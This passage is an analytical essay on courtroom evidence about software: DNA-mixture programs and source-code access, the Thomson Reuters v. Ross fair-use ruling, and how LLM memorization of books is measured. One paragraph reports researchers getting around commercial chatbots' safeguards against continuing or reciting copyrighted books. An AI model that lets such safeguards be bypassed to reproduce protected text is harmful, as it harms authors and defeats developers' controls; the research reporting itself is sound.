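Neff had also relied on the disagreement between her two experts. Sutton rejected this because one of them, Krane, was president of the firm that employed the defence's expert, Nathan Adams, and had already worked on the case for Gissantaner. Prosecutors had told Neff about both connections. Krane's criticisms may still have been sound, but Neff should not have treated him as neutral.

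Sutton found it puzzling that Neff trusted STRmix's estimate of 7 percent but not its likelihood ratio. Neff's distinction is defensible, though, because a rough estimate can show that a sample is too small to yield a precise one.

Sutton ruled before the 2023 amendment to Rule 702, and some of his language about leaving doubts to the jury now looks too permissive. The result might well be the same under the amended rule, because he also found that the laboratory had applied the method reliably.

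### Access to TrueAllele's code

Gissantaner's defence had access to STRmix's source code, the human-readable instructions that make up the program. Adams reviewed it and testified that the developers had not followed basic software engineering practices. Sutton observed that the defence had not yet used its access to undermine the program's general reliability. Corey Pickett's lawyers had no comparable access to TrueAllele, a competing program.

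In April 2017, police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a group of people, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Pickett and found a revolver and a ski mask along the route he had taken. Conventional DNA analysis identified him as the main contributor to two samples from the mask but could not interpret the samples from the guns. Cybergenetics analysed the remaining data with its TrueAllele software and linked him to the revolver as well. New Jersey applied the *Frye* test of general acceptance in criminal cases, and Cybergenetics' co-founder Mark Perlin testified for two days at the hearing. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the software's source code, and the trial judge eventually refused to order access on the defence's terms.

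The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that ruling in February 2021. The judges reasoned that a program can implement sound mathematics incorrectly, and that nobody outside the company had checked whether TrueAllele did. Of 36 validation studies, seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin had written six of those with colleagues and advised on the seventh. Eighteen courts had refused to order an independent review of the code, but the judges called these rulings a "house of cards", because later courts had relied on an early Pennsylvania ruling based on Perlin's testimony and studies. New Jersey's Supreme Court had also set a precedent for disclosure when it made a breathalyser manufacturer disclose its code, in which reviewers found errors.

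Under the ruling, a defendant can get the code only by showing a particular need for it. The trial judge considers four things: whether the request has a rational basis, including support from an expert; how specific it is; how a court order can protect the company's secrets; and anything else relevant. Pickett met the test with a detailed statement from Adams, the same expert as in *Gissantaner*. The judges also cited Neff's opinion on the need for independent review, a month before the Sixth Circuit overturned her decision.

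Both sides accepted that a court order should keep the code confidential, but they disagreed about its terms.

| | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Supervised and filmed, on a computer that accepts no storage devices | On a separate computer supplied by the company, with any software the expert needs |
| Notes | By hand, then surrendered to the company | Notes and short excerpts of code for the expert's report |
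| Penalty for a breach | Automatic liability of $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions |
| People with a stake in a competitor | Barred | Barred |

Cybergenetics later agreed to let the expert keep the notes. The appeals court left the details to the trial judge but objected to limiting the expert to handwritten notes and to the automatic penalty, which it had not found in any similar order. It also ordered access to related records, such as design documents, bug reports and change logs.

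Perlin had argued that reviewing the code was impractical because TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines. At ten lines an hour, a person would need 17,000 working hours, or roughly eight and a half years, to read them. The judges instead concluded that if reading would take that long, the company's offer to let an expert look at the code and take notes by hand was of little use. Adams wanted to run and test the code as well as read it. The estimate assumes that a reviewer would study every line at the same slow pace, so it is not a good measure of how long a targeted review would take.

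### What code reviews and validation tests can find

The clearest case for reviewing code comes from FST, a program that New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge ordered the release of the code, a review found that under certain conditions FST dropped loci from its calculation without notifying the user, a behavior absent from the published descriptions and validation materials. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division, this caused the program to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner's office phased out FST.

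The court's account of STRmix is less convincing. It stated that independent reviewers of the code had uncovered false results in sixty cases. Two software experts who filed a brief in *Pickett* wrote only that a coding error had affected sixty Australian cases, 24 of which needed new likelihood ratios. Elsewhere in its opinion, the court conceded that testing, not code review, had first revealed the errors. In STRmix (2021), the developers complained that several briefs had contained incorrect information about their program. Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021) reported that the prosecutors also asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information.

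Supporters of validation argue that a program should be judged by whether it gives the right answers on mixtures whose contributors are known. The FBI-sponsored working group's guidelines call for this kind of testing and do not require a review of the code. A code reviewer may find many faults that never affect a result. Validation also catches mistakes that a code review would miss, such as a correctly programmed model that does not suit very small samples, which was the main worry in *Gissantaner*.

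The appeals court answered that validation cannot settle the matter, because a likelihood ratio, unlike a breathalyser reading, has no true value to check it against. The court was only partly right. Nobody can measure whether 49 million is the correct number, but scientists can check how often people whose DNA is not in the sample receive high ratios, and compare the result with the limit that the mathematics predicts. The stronger objection is that validation covers only the samples and the software version tested. FST had passed several validation studies, but its hidden function may have been added later. According to a brief by the technology group Upturn, the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every study the prosecutors cited. Repeating the validation after each update would address much of this problem, but the tests could still miss a fault that appears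 only with unusual samples. An expert who has the code can look for such a fault directly.

### The standards institute's review and later rulings

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, issued a draft review of the science in 2021 and received 63 sets of comments on it (NIST, 2024). In the final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) found too little public data for outsiders to assess independently how reliable probabilistic genotyping is. This finding supports Krane's complaint about missing results, though it does not show that the programs are unreliable. Hari Iyer had previously argued, with a fellow NIST statistician, that a single likelihood ratio hides the personal choices that went into it.

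In *United States v. Russell* (2024), the Ninth Circuit relied on the draft when it found that a judge's failure to hold a *Daubert* hearing on STRmix was not harmless error. The draft had warned that complex mixtures with little DNA lacked "established and accepted criteria". The final version omitted that warning, as Judge Bove pointed out for the Third Circuit in *United States v. Anderson* (2026). The final version kept the finding about public data, but Bove held that *Daubert* does not require an independent outside review.

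*Anderson* is the federal decision that contrasts most directly with *Pickett*. Police found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identity card, and TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The court admitted the evidence and refused access to the source code, because "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device". The defence had received the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, the use of a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 DNA profiles for testing it. A defence expert had also seen the code under a court order in an earlier case, but identified no specific fault in it at the hearing. Judge Bove declined to count computer scientists among the experts whose views matter for general acceptance, whereas the New Jersey judges had insisted on including them.

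Cybergenetics had also run Anderson's data through five programs from other developers and got similar ratios. This is good evidence against a serious coding error in his case, because all the programs would need to have the same fault, although they could share a mistaken assumption. The expert's estimated error rate of one in 146 trillion is much less informative, because no one could have observed an error that rare and the figure does not account for contamination or a mislabelled sample.

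Other courts have mostly sided with the vendors. New York's highest court upheld the use of TrueAllele in 2022 without requiring disclosure of the code, even though New York also applies *Frye*. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Admissibility* lists rulings up to October 2026, almost all in the company's favour, but none from New Jersey. In March 2025, however, the Superior Court of New Jersey (2025) held a hearing on two versions of STRmix and refused to exclude the results in the prosecution of Paul Caneiro.

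Defendants still win some challenges that focus on a particular laboratory and sample. *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a case page from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, reports that in March 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six biological relatives had used, partly because of gaps in the laboratory's capabilities. Relatives' DNA is especially hard to separate because they share many alleles.

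## Training a search tool on legal summaries: Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

In the DNA cases, defendants wanted to find out how a program worked, but the parties in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* largely agreed on that and disputed the legal consequences. Ross, a legal research start-up, trained a search tool on questions that hired lawyers had written from Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions. The tool's users never saw the summaries. Ross argued that it had used the summaries only to train software on the patterns of legal language, and that US copyright law permits this as fair use.

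Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge in Delaware, left that argument to a jury in 2023 but rejected it himself in February 2025. The Third Circuit affirmed the 2025 ruling on 29 September 2026. This was the first decision by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training.

### How Ross trained the tool

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, one of the largest legal research services. Its editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in a decision, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Anyone may copy the decisions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

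Ross's founders, three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to build a tool that let lawyers ask questions in plain English instead of searching by keyword. It would respond with passages from about ten million judicial opinions. Ross asked to license Westlaw's content for training, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then hired a company called LegalEase. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) explained for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded great, good, topical or irrelevant according to how fully they answered it.

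This kind of training adjusts the model's weights until passages with high grades tend to score above passages with low grades for the same question. LegalEase's drafters turned thousands of headnotes into questions because that was an easy way to write them. The passage they graded "great" was usually the one Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote, so Ross got many of its answers from Westlaw as well as its questions. The answers may well have been more useful for a search tool, but copyright protects an editor's wording much more readily than the fact that a passage supports a point of law, and the rulings against Ross concerned the wording.

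### Comparing the texts

LegalEase's lawyers had access to Westlaw and a guide to making questions from headnotes, which included an instruction not to simply copy and paste. Even so, a question that resembled a headnote did not prove copying, because headnotes often follow the language of the opinion. A lawyer who had read only the opinion might have written much the same question.

To tell whether a question was drawn from the headnote or the opinion, one has to compare all three texts. The real questions and headnotes are under seal, so Bibas (2025), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, made up an example from a well-known Supreme Court decision on originality. The opinion in the example has the phrase "original, as the term is used in copyright", and adds in brackets that the author must not have copied from other works. His invented headnote changes the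 phrase to "originality, for copyright purposes" and omits the brackets. The invented question makes the same two changes, so its writer probably worked from the headnote.

The reasoning resembles a likelihood ratio. A match between question and headnote is strong evidence of copying only if the match would be unlikely without copying, which is true only where the headnote's wording differs from the opinion's. If the headnote quotes the opinion word for word, the match doesn't help determine which one the drafter used.

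Ross's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, first identified the headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled and that differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas treated her report as a concession that LegalEase had copied those headnotes, then checked by reading the texts one by one.

| Number of headnotes | What they were |
|---|---|
| 21,787 | Those Ross asked Bibas to clear it of infringing |
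| 5,367 | A batch on which Thomson Reuters wanted judgment without trial; Bibas refused, because its argument did not show copying |
| 3,384 | Those on Frederiksen-Cross's list |
| 2,830 | Those left on the list after setting aside 554 with disputed copyright registrations |
| 2,243 | Those for which Bibas found copying so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree |

The opinion is inconsistent about whether Bibas read 2,830 sets of texts or all 3,384. Either way, he left several hundred headnotes for trial even though Ross's own expert had put them on the list, which suggests that he was applying a strict standard. He was well placed to apply it, because the test is whether an ordinary user of the product would find the copy substantially similar, and a judge is an ordinary user of headnotes. He did not need to understand machine learning, because people had done the copying before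 Ross trained anything. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that LegalEase had copied headnotes or that Ross was responsible for it.

Bibas was less precise about how Ross used the memos. There had been some confusion about whether the company used all of them. Its lawyer said that it had used 80 percent for initial training and 20 percent for later validation, and Bibas concluded that it had used practically all of them to train its AI. Strictly speaking, developers don't train on validation examples but hold them back to test the model on material that has not influenced its weights. The error made no difference here, since the memos contained the copied wording however Ross used them, but it could matter in a suit over what a model has retained.

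Bibas also could not tell from reading the headnotes how much their wording had contributed to the tool. An expert could have tested this by training a second version on questions written without Westlaw and comparing how well the two versions ranked passages. But under Bibas's interpretation of the law by 2025, the result would have been nearly irrelevant.

### Why Bibas changed his mind

Ross called its use of the headnotes intermediate copying, meaning copying during development that leaves no copy in the finished product. It had turned the headnotes into numerical data about the relationships among legal words. The leading precedents involve video games. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), a company copied Sony's code while developing software that let people play Sony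 games on a personal computer. In both cases, the court held that the copying was fair use.

In his 2023 opinion, Bibas thought these precedents might cover Ross, depending on what its software had done. If the software had only studied language patterns in the headnotes to find passages from opinions, he considered the copying transformative, meaning it served a new purpose. If Ross had used the headnotes to reproduce the editors' creative drafting, the precedents would not help Ross. He left that factual question to a jury.

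Bibas studied the materials again before the trial, which was scheduled for August 2024, then postponed it and invited new motions. He wrote that he had new information as well as a new understanding, but most of the reasons he gave for changing course were legal. He now distinguished the video game cases on two grounds. They concerned computer code, which serves a function in a way that prose does not, and the companies had to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas inside it. Ross did not have to copy headnotes to learn the law, since it could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them from the opinions. Bibas relied instead on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court compared the broad purposes of the original and the later use. Westlaw's headnotes and Ross's tool both help lawyers find decisions, so he ruled that the use was not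 transformative.

This is why an experiment on the headnotes' wording would hardly have helped Ross. Either the tool would have worked just as well without the headnotes, which would make the copying unnecessary, or it would have worked worse, which would mean Ross had profited from the editors' work without paying for it.

The point about necessity is persuasive on these facts, but the distinction between code and prose is weaker. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that Bibas did not engage with rulings in favour of plagiarism detectors, library digitisation for text analysis and a search engine for books. Those systems copied prose, often whole books or essays, for another purpose. Bibas cited the Google Books ruling elsewhere in his opinion. A better reason to distinguish that ruling is that Google's search engine did not replace the books,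 whereas Ross wanted lawyers to use its tool instead of Westlaw.

Two other changes took the rest of the fair use dispute away from the jury. In 2023 Bibas thought a headnote's originality depended on how much it overlapped with the opinion. In 2025 he compared the editor to a sculptor choosing what to cut from a block of marble, and concluded that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion is original. Ross replied, in a brief that Law360 quotes, that an editor cannot turn a sentence nobody owns into someone's property by isolating it. Bibas did not need his conclusion about copied headnotes for the 2,243 headnotes, because he had included only those worded differently from the opinions.

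The judge also changed his approach to market harm. In 2023 he wanted a jury to consider whether Thomson Reuters would use headnotes to train its own tools or sell them as training data. By 2025 he had found no new facts about a market for training data, but he no longer thought Thomson Reuters needed to supply them. He held that an effect on a potential market was enough, and that Ross, which had the burden of proving fair use, had not shown that no such market existed or that its copying would not harm it.

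Ross's main technical claim was that users never received a headnote. Bibas found this undisputed, and for that reason he decided the third fair use factor, the amount taken, in Ross's favour. He also decided the second factor for Ross, because headnotes are less creative than novels. But he decided the first and fourth factors, which he considered more important, against Ross.

### The appeal

Bibas allowed an immediate appeal on originality and fair use, issues he called "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026). Ross's lawyer told the appeals judges that the ruling threatened "the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). Montgomery-Reeves wrote for all three judges that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

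Ritti and Whitford (2026) report in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the June 2026 argument on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. The comparison with *Sega* and *Sony* was a weak answer to either question because Ross, unlike a company that has to take apart a rival's program to see how it works, already had the judicial opinions that its tool was meant to search.

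Ross's best recent precedent was the Third Circuit's own April 2026 decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes*. UpCodes had republished, word for word, technical standards that governments had written into building codes, and the court found that this was probably fair use because it told people what the law is. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that ASTM had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. Thomson Reuters had much better evidence of this. Ross had run advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped customers would use it as a substitute, and some law firms had switched.

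The panel held that Ross had aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for a "highly similar purpose". That conclusion depends on how broadly one describes the purpose. The purposes differ if described narrowly, since Westlaw shows headnotes to people who want to read them, while Ross fed them to software. But both companies used headnotes to help lawyers find relevant decisions, and Ross's lawyer conceded that the two products were the same to a user "at some level". Testing the software could not establish how broadly to describe the purpose. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the panel found the use minimally transformative, which would make its view slightly more favorable to Ross than Bibas's had been.

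Bibas noted that the parties disagreed about whether Thomson Reuters used headnotes to improve Westlaw's search tool. This seems to have been more settled by the time of the second court, where Montgomery-Reeves stated without qualification that the company had used them to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function. If it had, the purposes were similar even on the narrow description.

### What the ruling means for generative AI

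Both courts limited what they were deciding. Bibas warned that only non-generative AI was before him, and Montgomery-Reeves explained that Ross's system was not generative because it created no new expression. Thomson Reuters had asked for this limit, telling the court in its brief that "this is not a generative AI case", according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*.

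It is unclear which side the difference favours. A developer whose chatbot sometimes recites memorized text cannot claim, as Ross could, that the training material never reaches users. But Ross's tool had a single use, which Westlaw already served, while a language model can do many things that a novel cannot. Two California judges had already relied on that kind of difference in use in 2025 when they found training on books highly transformative.

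Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Developers have reason to worry if their products compete directly with what they trained on, as a chatbot would if it summarised the news for people who would otherwise have read the newspaper. The panel's reasons, a similar purpose and direct competition, would apply to such a product whether or not it generates text. They apply much less clearly to a model that was trained on novels but is mostly used to write emails and software.

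The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that favours broad access to writing, had supported Ross in the appeal. Its response, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), accused the court of harming fair use and of getting the merger doctrine wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Westlaw's guidelines give the merger objection some force. Editors must state the law accurately, generally follow the court's language and try to stay within 800 characters, so two competent editors could easily write almost the same sentence. But the objection is weakest for the 2,243 headnotes in this case, because Bibas picked them for not tracking the opinion's wording, which means each point could be put in at least one other way. The objection would be much stronger against a copyright claim to headnotes that quote the opinion.

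Ross petitioned the full Third Circuit for rehearing in November 2026, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at each step, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December, Faisal reports. Ross, which shut down its business in early 2021, now plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. If the justices decline, the case can return to Delaware, where a jury may still have to decide which of the 2,243 headnotes had a valid copyright and whether Ross infringed any of the thousands that Bibas left open.

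## How memorization is measured

In *Ross*, Judge Bibas could find copying by comparing texts. In the suits over generative AI, the parties also argue about whether the model's weights contain a copy, and an expert has to infer this from the model's outputs.

Cooper and Grimmelmann observed that parties, courts and scholars disagree about what memorization is. They define it as a property of a model's weights, regardless of what users see, so a million chat logs that never reproduce a chapter would not show that the model hasn't memorized it. Their definition also leaves out style, but Mealey's *Authors* (2026) reports that an expert for a proposed class of authors in California has offered the opinion that a model memorizes their styles as well as their works.

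Extracting a passage from a model can prove that the model memorized it, but a failed attempt is very weak evidence that it did not. The expert may have used the wrong prompt, a guardrail may have blocked the output, or the model may produce the passage only once in a million tries.

### Completing a passage

In the standard test, a researcher takes 100 tokens from a text in the training data, prompts the model with the first 50 (about 37 English words) and checks whether the next 50 match the original exactly. In the simplest version, the software always picks the most probable next token, so there is only one continuation and the result is yes or no. The test suits models that simply continue a text but works badly on chatbots, which developers have trained to reply instead.

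A yes-or-no test of whether a model has memorized a passage can mislead, because most systems pick tokens partly at random. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an early Meta model. When the software always picks the most probable token, the continuation departs slightly from Fitzgerald's wording, so the passage does not count as memorized. With ordinary random sampling, the model produces Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven.

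The probabilistic version of the test measures that rate. The probability *p* of the exact passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model gives to the first correct token after the prompt, *p*₂ is the probability it gives to the second correct token given the first, and so on. The researcher can read off all these probabilities by running the whole passage through the model once, without generating any text. Anyone with the weights can do this, but someone testing a commercial chatbot from outside usually cannot see the probabilities.

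If a user sends the same prompt *n* times, the chance of missing the passage every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Small differences per token make an enormous difference over 50 tokens.

| Average probability per token | *p* for the 50-token passage | Tries for an even chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | about 0.005 | about 134 |
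| 0.3 | about 10^−26 | about 10^26 |

A single user who sent the prompt would rarely get the exact text of a passage in the middle row. If a million people sent the same prompt, about 5,000 would get it, so the passage's practical importance depends on how likely people are to send that prompt.

### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues ran this calculation along the full length of 200 books for each of 14 open-weight models, which are models whose developers have released the weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. They picked half the books at random. The rest included well-known titles, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

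The researchers took a 100-token window at the start of a book, calculated *p* for the window's second half, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 windows. They counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1 percent, which requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted passage.

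Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 96.3 percent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The figure is lower under stricter thresholds, and it is quite different for other models and for other books, such as *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

| Minimum *p* | *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter*, Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim*, Llama 3.1 70B |
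|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 43.3% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A percentage of this kind means little without its threshold. The 42 percent in the headline of Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* is close to the share of passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. A lower threshold would have given a more alarming figure, 96 percent, for the same model and book.

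Averages across many books can also hide how much of a single book a model has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6 percent of randomly chosen Books3 passages. Developers can cite low averages like this to call memorization a rare bug. But a copyright claim concerns a particular work, so the average is nearly useless to both the work's owner and the developer defending against the claim.

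Even models of similar size memorized very different amounts of the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 6 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent for DeepSeek V1 67B. Newer Llama models generally memorized more than older ones of the same size. Models memorized popular books the most, probably in part because passages from them also appear on many websites, and repetition in the training data makes memorization more likely. Developers can reduce memorization by removing duplicates before training. The variation is also a problem for class actions, because an expert who finds one author's novel in a model has shown very little about whether the model memorized another author's.

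High coverage does not mean that a reader could extract the book from the model. Doing so with the window method would require half the book for the prompts. *Harry Potter* was an exception. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had it continue from its own output, adding only the chapter headings. They used beam search, which follows several of the most probable continuations at once and keeps the best. The resulting text scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Beam search involves no chance, so an opposing expert who repeats the experiment should get the same text.

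### What a failed test can miss

The result can depend heavily on the length of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts. An expert who tested only the shorter prompts could have told a court in good faith that the model had memorized little of the novel.

The test for exact matches also does not count a copy with one word changed, although Lemley and Cooper point out that copyright does not require identical duplication. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact wording had a probability of 14 percent, but adding two slightly different versions brought the total to 36 percent. For some other passages, the exact version had no chance of appearing, while near-exact versions together had a probability above 85 percent. In a sample of Wikipedia passages, Cooper and colleagues could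 extract 1.42 percent from the open model OLMo 2 32B when they required exact matches and 2.57 percent when they allowed small differences.

Near-exact copies are harder to count because there are so many possible versions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing up to two tokens in a 50-token passage gives more than a trillion. An expert could instead run the prompt repeatedly and count the close matches, but this can take a very large number of tries. If the near-exact versions have a combined probability of 1 percent, 50 tries will produce none of them about 60 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A reliable estimate of a probability of 0.1 percent takes roughly 100,000 tries. The researchers instead adapt beam search and add up the probabilities of the close matches it finds. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the combined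 probability with about as much computation as 20 tries, although the true total may be higher.

### Books from commercial models

Open-weight models are easy to test but have few guardrails. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, and supplied at most a short extract from each book's opening. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order.

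| Model | Share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

*Harry Potter* was again unusual. Most of the other attempts recovered 10 percent of a book or less, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, as GPT-4.1's 4 percent came to about 3,200 words. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published at the end of July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting training data, and none of the models could continue it.

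The table does not rank the models by how much they memorized, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 would not continue a book's opening until the researchers got around their safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once, although the researchers later had to get around Gemini's safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. The effort needed could matter to a court deciding whether the developer or the user is responsible for an output. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect its safeguards more than what its weights store.

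Some of the output was imitation rather than extraction. When GPT-4.1 was given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the novel's characters and events, but no passage met the standard for a match. This output might still raise a copyright question because it borrows characters and plot, but it is not evidence that the model memorized the wording.

Tests on commercial systems are also hard to repeat because the developer can change the model or its filters at any time. By late November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. An opposing expert might therefore need the developer to preserve the old version and provide access to it.

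### Ruling out other explanations

A chatbot given the first sentence of *Harry Potter* and told to repeat it will usually do so, whether or not it has seen the book before. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran this deliberately flawed test on 3,000 passages from OLMo 2's training data and 3,000 that the model could not have seen. It repeated 70.1 percent of the training passages and 70.6 percent of the others. Without the unseen passages for comparison, the 70.1 percent might have been mistaken for massive memorization.

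The researchers recommend a comparison of this kind for every extraction claim. An expert scores the suspect passage, then scores unseen passages of the same type and length in exactly the same way. If *N* is the number of unseen passages and *k* is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect one, the expert calculates:

(*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1)

A small result means that unseen text almost never scores as well as the suspect passage. The expert limits how often the test will wrongly report memorization by deciding beforehand how small the result must be. With 5,000 unseen passages, the expert can guarantee a false-positive rate as low as about 0.02 percent. *Daubert* lists a method's error rate among its factors, and few earlier extraction studies could supply one. The guarantee holds only if the unseen passages resemble the suspect passage in everything else that affects the score,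 which opposing experts can dispute.

Completing a short passage correctly often doesn't show that a model memorized it, because the model may be able to predict the text without having seen it. Researchers prompted OLMo 2 32B with the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data. When the model had to supply the next ten tokens, it got 7.5 percent of the training passages right and about 1.8 percent of the unseen ones. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore just predictable English. When it had to supply 50 tokens, it completed 0.74 percent of the training passages and only one passage from the unseen set, which turned out to be in the training data.

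It is difficult to find text that a model has certainly never seen, because even a new book may quote old ones. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel that the researchers used as unseen text, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and they had to remove such passages first.

Quotations can also mislead an expert about which sources a developer used. In the study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Microsoft had not trained Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, and the researchers could extract only widely quoted lines, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. Phi 4 had probably memorized these from other sources. Extracting a famous quotation proves that the wording was in the training data, but not that the developer used the book in which the expert found it.

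A prompt can give away the answer without instructing the model to repeat it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper by Xinyue Liu and colleagues, which reported that some models could reproduce 85 to 90 percent of a copyrighted book. Liu's team further trained commercial and open models on other books, then gave them detailed plot summaries and asked for the corresponding passages. They generated 100 versions of each passage and counted any run of five or more words that matched text anywhere in the book.

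Cooper objects that five words are far too few, since the field's usual minimum is 50 tokens. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel. The summaries made chance matches more likely, because they supplied names, events and sometimes the book's own phrases. Liu's team discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model can still combine scattered words from a summary into a phrase that matches the book. If the summary mentions Frodo, Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a good writer might well produce "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having memorized it.

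Liu's team did not run the whole procedure on books that the models had never seen, so nobody knows how much of the 85 to 90 percent is memorization. The team also tested models that it had trained further on invented stories instead of real books. It described the result as "near-zero extraction", but GPT-4o's measured coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* in that test was still 19.4 percent. In 24 of the study's 243 combinations of book and model, measured coverage was 20 to 51 percent even though no output contained more than 20 consecutive words from the passage it was meant to reproduce.

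Cooper has a stake in the dispute, having co-written the main competing studies, and has not run the missing comparison either. The criticism still seems right about the headline figure. It does not affect the longest passages that Liu's team found, which ran to around 460 words, and Cooper accepts those as genuine extraction. The distinction matters in practice because actual and prospective plaintiffs had told Cooper that they wanted to cite the paper.

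### Memorized text that nobody could extract

The study of 200 books used a deliberately cautious threshold of 0.1 percent. To find out how low the threshold could go, *First Principles* paired older books with recent ones by the same author and took the score of the highest-scoring passage in each recent book as the most that predictability alone could explain. For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds lay between 10^−27 and 10^−21, or an average of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 per token. A passage like the one in the bottom row of the first table therefore has about the lowest probability that would still be evidence of memorization.

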